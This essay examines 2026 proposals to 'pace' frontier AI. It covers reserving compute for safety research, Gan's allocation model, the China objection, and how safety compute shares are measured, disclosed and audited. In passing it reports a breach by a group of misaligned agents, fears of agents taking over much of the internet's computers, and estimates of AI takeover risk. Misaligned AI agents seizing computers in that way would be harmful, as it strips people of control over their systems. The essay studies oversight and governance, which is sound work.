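A company with no idle chips can give its safety researchers more compute only by taking it from something else. Taking it from customers limits their use of today's models without delaying the next one, while taking it from capability research makes the next model arrive later. Many people who want a larger share of compute for safety welcome the delay because it gives safety research time to catch up. Deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable AI while letting people keep using existing systems has become known as pacing.

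### The 2026 debate about pacing

The word comes from "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by employees of AI companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among the first signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

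On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

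Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. In November he added a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Greg Casar replied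 that AI too powerful for people to control should be banned outright.

The AI Futures Project had published more detailed options in August, a week after the employees' statement. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Training could later resume under minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research. An alternative to minimum shares is to bar companies from using an AI model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk at each company.

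Safety research under the 25% minimum would have to be "transparent", meaning that companies publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would therefore pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Inspectors would only need to check that the work was published, not decide whether it counted as safety research. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their newest models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% and raising the minimum once the publication rules work.

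The risk ceiling is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

This is close to the 40% that the AI Futures Project gives as an example of what American regulation might achieve, down from 75% at full speed. The project calls the threshold enormously high. A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total. If the slowdown extended the dangerous period to 30 months and the companies used their full allowance, the chance would be 60%.

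### Three shares and one square root

The minimum shares of 70% and 25% would probably give customers more compute than they have now, so capability research would pay for everything. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines whether it should. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. Throughout, a company divides its compute three ways:

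capability research + safety research + customers = 100%

It starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The speed of progress depends on how good the current AI is at research and on the square root of the compute that capability research gets:

speed = productivity of current AI × √(research share × total compute)

Halving the research share therefore cuts the speed to 71% of what it was (√0.5 = 0.71). If the company's total compute stayed the same, the 18 months would become about 25.5. But Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a delayed company has more chips at each later stage than it would have had without the delay. It finishes after 22 months, about four months late.

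By the same equation, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, would reduce the speed to 32% and lengthen the period from 18 months to 33. The AI Futures Project expects the published safety research to advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In that case, the period would last 28 months.

### Why slower isn't automatically safer

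Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. The first is a risk per month, because a powerful model has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions for as long as it is running. The second is a risk per step of progress, because training a stronger model is dangerous however long the company takes to do it. Slowing down adds months of exposure and leaves the risk per step unchanged.

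Suppose that reaching a new level of capability carries a 3% risk and that each month spent there adds 1%. A company that moves on after two months runs a total risk of about 5%. If it stays for four months instead, the total is about 7%. The slower company is safer only if what its safety researchers learn in the extra time cuts that total by more than about 29%.

In Gan's model the researchers do learn enough. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both kinds of risk by the same proportion. Moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more risk than moving one from customers, because it also gives the researchers more time before each new level. That advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. If the company learned nothing from safety research, moving compute to it from capability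 research would increase the risk.

### Who can give it up more cheaply

Customers are worse off in both cases, because they either lose compute directly or wait longer for better models. If capability research gives up the compute, customers may also wait longer for a larger share of the chips, since the company stops needing half its compute for capability research only once development ends. If customers can then use all of the freed chips, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay harms them a lot. Delay harms them much less if their share stays at 45% because they can use none of the freed chips, perhaps because chips installed for training are badly suited to serving customers.

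The table compares taking one percentage point of compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, with the figures for customers set to 100. It starts from a policy in which customers have already given up about ten points, leaving 50% of compute for capability research, 15% for safety and 35% for customers.

| Source of the extra point | Risk removed | Services customers lose | Risk removed per unit lost |
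|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 125 | 168 | 0.7 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 125 | 94 | 1.3 |

Taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers will receive more than 63.5% of compute after development ends. Below that share, capability research should give up some compute too.

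The better source also depends on how much compute safety needs. Gan mostly considers policies under which customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Services grow with the square root of customers' compute, so this loss corresponds to a 22% cut in their chips. Each further percentage point of services lost hurts customers more than the last. When the loss exceeds about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers will get all the freed chips.

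### How far the risk falls

In Gan's model, taking compute from customers to give safety a constant share of about 15% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using the compute early lowers it to 51% for the same total loss to customers. Safety then starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects the company for longer, and taking compute early harms customers less because the early models are less useful to them. At this level of loss to customers, timing matters more than where the compute comes from, because also taking some from capability research would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point.

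If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, early spending reduces it to 14%. In both cases, the policy nearly halves the sum of the risks over the whole period. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a sum of 1.39 (because e^−1.39 = 0.25), which falls to 0.71, and a 25% chance corresponds to a sum of 0.29, which falls to 0.15. The same policy would lower a 5% risk to 2.6%.

These starting points are assumptions or estimates, not findings. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example", and the 25% comes from a group of forecasters who estimated the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. A person's own estimate of the risk doesn't affect Gan's answer about whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research, but it affects how much they would expect the policy to achieve. Someone who starts at 75% would expect the same compute to lower the chance of catastrophe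 by 24 percentage points, while someone who starts at 5% would expect it to fall by 2.4 points.

### Testing the assumptions about safety research

The size of the reduction depends most on how much safety research achieves. Gan bases that figure on another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would have the same effect. This implies very productive research, since even with a safety share of only 5%, the company learns enough to halve all later risk about every eight months. Anthropic's AI agents, however, made rapid progress only on problems where people could score the results.

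The next table shows how the results of Gan's model differ when one assumption changes and the underlying danger stays the same. The policy reserves a constant 14.5% of compute for safety, taken from the compute that would otherwise serve customers.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
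| It is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| It is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the time AI is strongest | 87% | 77% |
| A quarter of the final monthly risk remains after development ends | 96% | 85% |
| All of it remains | 99.98% | 99% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, nearly tripling its compute hardly helps. The bottom rows test another optimistic assumption, that the danger disappears once AI outperforms the top experts. Gan argues that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. People who doubt that would expect the same policy to help much less.

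The case for devoting compute to safety early depends on further assumptions. In the main version of the model, researchers learn as much from a 10% safety share at the start as they do 18 months later, when the company has eight times as many chips, so the same learning takes one-eighth as many chips at the start. The model also assumes that safety researchers learn equally fast from weak and strong AI models. Amodei would dispute this, since he thinks researchers could learn little from the weak models of 2023. The AI Futures Project also considers time late in the process more valuable, because more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before it could make sense to raise safety's share of compute relative to customers'.

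### Testing who should pay

The 63.5% break-even point barely changes when Gan varies the starting risk or the length of the period. It depends much more on how the company divides its compute at the start. If more than 64% goes to capability research, taking away one percentage point causes little delay, and the safety compute should come from capability research regardless of what happens to the freed chips. If less than 42% goes to capability research, the safety compute should come from customers.

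Real companies may be on either side of Gan's limit, which is a research share of 64%. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Because the other 73% or more is above the limit, Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the true research share could be below the limit.

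The value of extra compute to customers is also uncertain. Under the square-root assumption, quadrupling their compute doubles its value to them. If quadrupling it raised the value by only 41%, the first chips would matter far more to customers than the last ones, and further cuts would hurt them more. The safety compute should then come from capability research in every case. Early studies of how demand responds to price suggest that value does rise more slowly than the square root implies, though only over short periods.

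These tests weaken Gan's original case for taking the compute from customers. They don't settle what a real company should do, because the model has only one company and a regulator that can see and control how it uses every chip. The model includes no competitors that respond to the company's choices, and represents competition only by a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late.

### Legal authority and lost benefits

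It is unclear whether the US government could impose compute shares under existing law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but says that some of the proposals may need Congress's approval. An agency with the power to compel audits might need it too. The government has shown that it can hold back finished models. Besides the June restrictions on two Anthropic models, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models, according to Fortune (2026). Those cases concerned who may use a model, which is very different from telling a company how to divide its chips internally.

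A voluntary agreement also has legal problems. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants companies to set standards together while legislation is pending. Government support may not come soon, because President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

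Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could also postpone new cures and abundant robotic labour. Amodei made the same point from experience, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would reduce some of the loss, since people would get more use out of existing models, but it wouldn't help patients whose cure depends on a better model. Gan's figures leave out much of this loss because they measure services to customers and don't include a separate value for medical discoveries.

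Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, still want the government to prepare for pacing, with measures that would cost little if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. They think that with enough preparation, AI might even advance faster and spread more widely than it does today while the risks stay manageable.

### Whether China would take the lead

The most common objection is that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed and overtake American ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, concluded in a December 2026 analysis that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it.

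Chinese models are now about six or seven months behind American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American companies closely, which it calls "drafting". Drafting includes training on the outputs of American models, stealing secrets, and buying training data a few months after American companies do, when it is much cheaper. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too.

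Compute also gives the United States some room. The Institute for Progress, whose work ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies moved a tenth of all their compute from capability research to safety, cutting research from 50% to 40%, they would lose about one month:

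log₂(50 / 40) × 3.25 = 1.05

In Gan's model, the same shift delays the end of development by 1.3 months. A cut from 50% to 5% would delay it by nearly 11 months and leave an advantage of only about two months, assuming Chinese companies made no cuts. The China objection is therefore much stronger against the AI Futures Project's example shares than against a modest rise in safety compute.

These losses are smaller than those in the earlier calculation for a company acting alone, which counted only the growth of compute. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on past AI progress, which came from better algorithms as well as more chips. Neither calculation can show exactly when China would catch up.

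The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, and that the United States could speed up again if that became likely. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause if China joined it.

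The argument from drafting is weaker if Anthropic's new safeguards last. Anthropic says they may have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90–99%, in which case Chinese companies have already lost much of the help that an American slowdown would take away. They would probably be further behind, but a slowdown would hold them back less. If the safeguards fail, the gap is most likely to be in programming, where outsiders can still see a model's code and actions even when the company hides its reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, programming is also where Chinese companies are closest to the frontier, and it is the skill that matters most for AI that builds its successors.

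China could also choose to slow down. Amodei's September essay didn't make that easier, because he combined his call for cooperation with support for tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The American and Chinese governments have still agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

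## Measuring and verifying how much compute goes to safety

Whether an AI company keeps a promise to reserve a tenth of its research compute for safety may depend on whether compute that also serves other purposes counts. For example, one of its teams might build a tool that reads a model's internal activity. Safety researchers use the tool to look for hidden goals, and engineers use it to find faulty training data, so the next model is more capable and costs less to train.

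### What counts as safety compute

Other kinds of work are just as hard to categorize. A classifier that blocks misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, prevents harm. But it runs on customers' conversations, researchers learn little from it about controlling future models, and it lets the company sell a model that might be too dangerous to release without it. By testing whether a model can hack into computers, a company learns what precautions to take, but its engineers also learn how well the model can program. A training method that makes models follow instructions better may stop an agent from exceeding its orders, but customers will also pay for it.

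A company could classify this work by its purpose or by its effects. If it went by purpose, it could count all four projects as safety work, since each has safety as at least one of its aims. Effects are harder to disguise, but nobody can predict all the effects of a research project in advance.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that governments or companies could use to limit capability research. They want limits on the work it covers to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies reframe their projects to escape it, and they want experts to mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and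 for serving the public. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI.

This caution suits a limit on capability research, but it understates the share of compute that goes to safety. If the interpretability tool did not count toward a required minimum share, a company might drop it for less useful work that has no commercial value. Under a generous rule, the company could meet its target with projects that mainly improve its products. In Gan's model of compute allocation, committing to a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capability.

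Westover and Sheffield count some narrow product development, along with safety research, as non-capability work, so subtracting capability research from the total doesn't give the safety share. A company could cut its capability research and move the chips to product development without giving its safety researchers any more compute.

### One company's safety share, counted ten ways

A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute, of which 60 serve customers and 40 go to research. Of the research units, two run experiments on deceptive models, one tests for dangerous abilities, two run the interpretability tool and five go to improving instruction-following. Four of the customer units run misuse classifiers. Each row of the table adds one kind of work to the rows above it.

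| Work that counts as safety | Units | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on deceptive models | 2 | 2% | 5% |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 3 | 3% | 7.5% |
| The interpretability tool | 5 | 5% | 12.5% |
| Instruction-following | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| Misuse classifiers | 14 | 14% | 32% |

The 32% figure (14 / 44) applies if the company also counts the classifiers as research compute. The company could report anything from 2% to 32% without changing how it uses its chips.

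### Anthropic's measurement

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute, including the share that goes to safety. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

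Safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations, used 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which news outlets interpreted differently. A detailed Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that safety work used 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D, meaning work that Claude mostly completes by itself after a person sets the task. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the same interpretation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-led work used 12% of all R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of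 its research and development*, by Ghaffary, reports that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which changes both the denominator and the kind of work.

On the first reading, which the most detailed account supports, Anthropic's AI-led research leaned more towards safety than the rest of its research did. If AI-led work used a quarter of R&D compute, for example, safety's share of the other three-quarters would have been 4%:

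0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%

Safety research's share of Anthropic's total compute must be lower than 6%, because the company also uses compute to serve customers. If R&D took 73% of the total, roughly the share left after serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, safety research got about 4.4%.

A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a large training run was using 40% of the R&D compute that week. If the run had ended and left its chips idle, safety work's share of the R&D compute in use would have risen from 6% to 10%, even though safety researchers had no more chips than before.

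Anthropic calls its figures conservative. It also says that safety research often needs less compute than training the largest models, and that some of it depends more on human expertise. This is plausible, but a company that neglected safety could give the same explanation for a low share. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many requests for compute a company's safety teams made and how many it refused. OpenAI refused many requests from Leike's team, despite its 20% pledge.

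According to 박정환's summary, two checks would make the 6% more credible. Anthropic could publish its category definitions with the results so that readers could judge the rules themselves. Someone else could also rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work to see whether Anthropic had applied those rules correctly.

### Counting staff

Six months earlier, outsiders had tried to measure the companies' priorities by counting safety staff. A Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for staff numbers, but they declined. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to the column, which Mint carried in March 2026.

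Glass.ai used a broad definition that included fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. It also included people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis, which is a serious problem but doesn't involve losing control of AI. However, a search of public profiles will miss employees who don't mention safety online.

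OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but offered no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people who reduce risks from advanced AI. The objection is reasonable, since the count may leave out an engineer who spends half her time on safety, but it would be easier to believe if Anthropic had published a better figure.

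The staff share also depends on the denominator, because the 11,000 employees include non-researchers like lawyers and salespeople. If only a third were researchers, the same 373 people would be about 10% of research staff. The 3.4% therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute. Staff counts can still show large changes over time. In November, Anthropic began moving more than 100 people to safety and security projects, which would nearly double Glass.ai's figure for the company.

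### A public account of all compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use all their compute and let independent auditors check the figures. Their main aim is to make limits on capability research enforceable, but the same records would help outsiders check what share of compute goes to safety.

The company starts by **logging** every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who started it, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent, so auditors can trace a series of automated experiments back to its source. For a chatbot conversation, the log records the model, the amount of text, and whether the company will use the conversation for training. The log also includes the text unless the company has agreed not to keep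 the customer's data.

The next step is **classifying** the jobs. First, the company converts the hours on its different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Otherwise it could exaggerate its safety share by giving safety researchers its oldest chips. For example, if safety research gets 100 hours on old chips and capability research gets 100 hours on chips three times as fast, safety gets half the chip-hours but only a quarter of the compute.

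AI systems and people then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, so the interpretability tool and the work on instruction-following would not count toward the safety share. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare machines and new ones that it hasn't started using.

The third step is **disclosing** the results, perhaps every two weeks, together with an explanation of the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. The company also describes about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random so that larger projects are more likely to appear. Suppose that a tenth of the compute it labels as non-capability research is really capability research. The chance that at least one of the 30 projects is a mislabelled one is:

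1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45%. Repeated disclosures would give outsiders more opportunities to notice, but they would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure and how it might look after a company moved most of its capability compute to other uses.

| Use | Before | After |
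|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Even with this much detail disclosed, the safety share can be calculated in several ways. Before the change, non-capability R&D takes 4% of all compute, or 6% of R&D compute (4 / 68). Counting the misuse classifiers as well raises the share of all compute to 8%. After the change, non-capability R&D takes 11% of all compute but 37% of R&D compute. All of these percentages could overstate the share for safety research if non-capability R&D includes some product development.

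In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

### Auditing the figures

**Auditing** is the final and hardest step. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides it into two tasks: checking that the company uses the chips auditors can see in the way it claims, and checking that it isn't using chips they can't see. The log helps only with the first task. For the second, auditors need evidence from outside the log, such as records of chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity use.

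Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that a company could cheat by misclassifying capability research or by using compute outside the company. For example, it could have a rival's publicly available model do some of its research, and that work would run on the rival's chips.

Both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they aren't doing either. Executives might still deceive the auditors, or a group of employees might hide work from the executives.

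To discourage this, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures in a form that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully if they could be punished for getting them wrong.

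Dean and Larsen don't think their basic scheme could withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

If the 6% error is a share of all compute, it matters far more for checking a safety share than for checking a limit on capability research. Auditors could easily confirm a cut in capability compute from 66% to 20%, since the true figure would be no higher than 26%, but a company that reported using 4% for non-capability R&D might be doing none. If the error is 6% of each reported figure, the 4% could be off by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the audit would work for both purposes.

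Anyone enforcing a minimum safety share should therefore ask the company for a list of its largest safety projects and the compute each one received, as well as the total. Auditors could verify that list more easily than they could classify everything the company does.

### What outside reviewers have found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can discover when a company shares confidential data. In May 2026, METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had based part of its case on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

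The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the report understated how much AI development was accelerating (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which readers of that version couldn't have found out by themselves.

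METR's most extensive investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the data it saw, which included results from unreleased models, figures on training compute and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speedup to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

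METR had to let Anthropic remove confidential information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

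The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies give it free use of their models. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic's public report is a good reason to trust it. But it depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse to invite it back.

METR didn't test Anthropic's 6% figure in its investigation. Its questions were about the speed of capability research, and its published list of the data it examined doesn't include the share of compute that goes to safety.

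METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a company can speed up by using its chips more efficiently. This limits what any compute share can achieve. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. If capability researchers learned to get 3.3 times as much from each chip, they would be back where they started (66 / 20 = 3.3), and an accurate audit would still report 20%. Safety researchers might also get more from their chips, but nobody has measured whether they gain as much.

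OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity would capture some of these gains, but not those from post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that scores also depend on the data and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes companies hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't measure safety spending, so it could supplement an audit of compute but not replace one.

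Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like its 6%. They would need the category definitions, a random sample of jobs and an independent count of the company's chips. Publishing their result should be less sensitive than publishing METR's evidence, because a competitor couldn't learn how to build a better model from the share of compute that goes to safety.
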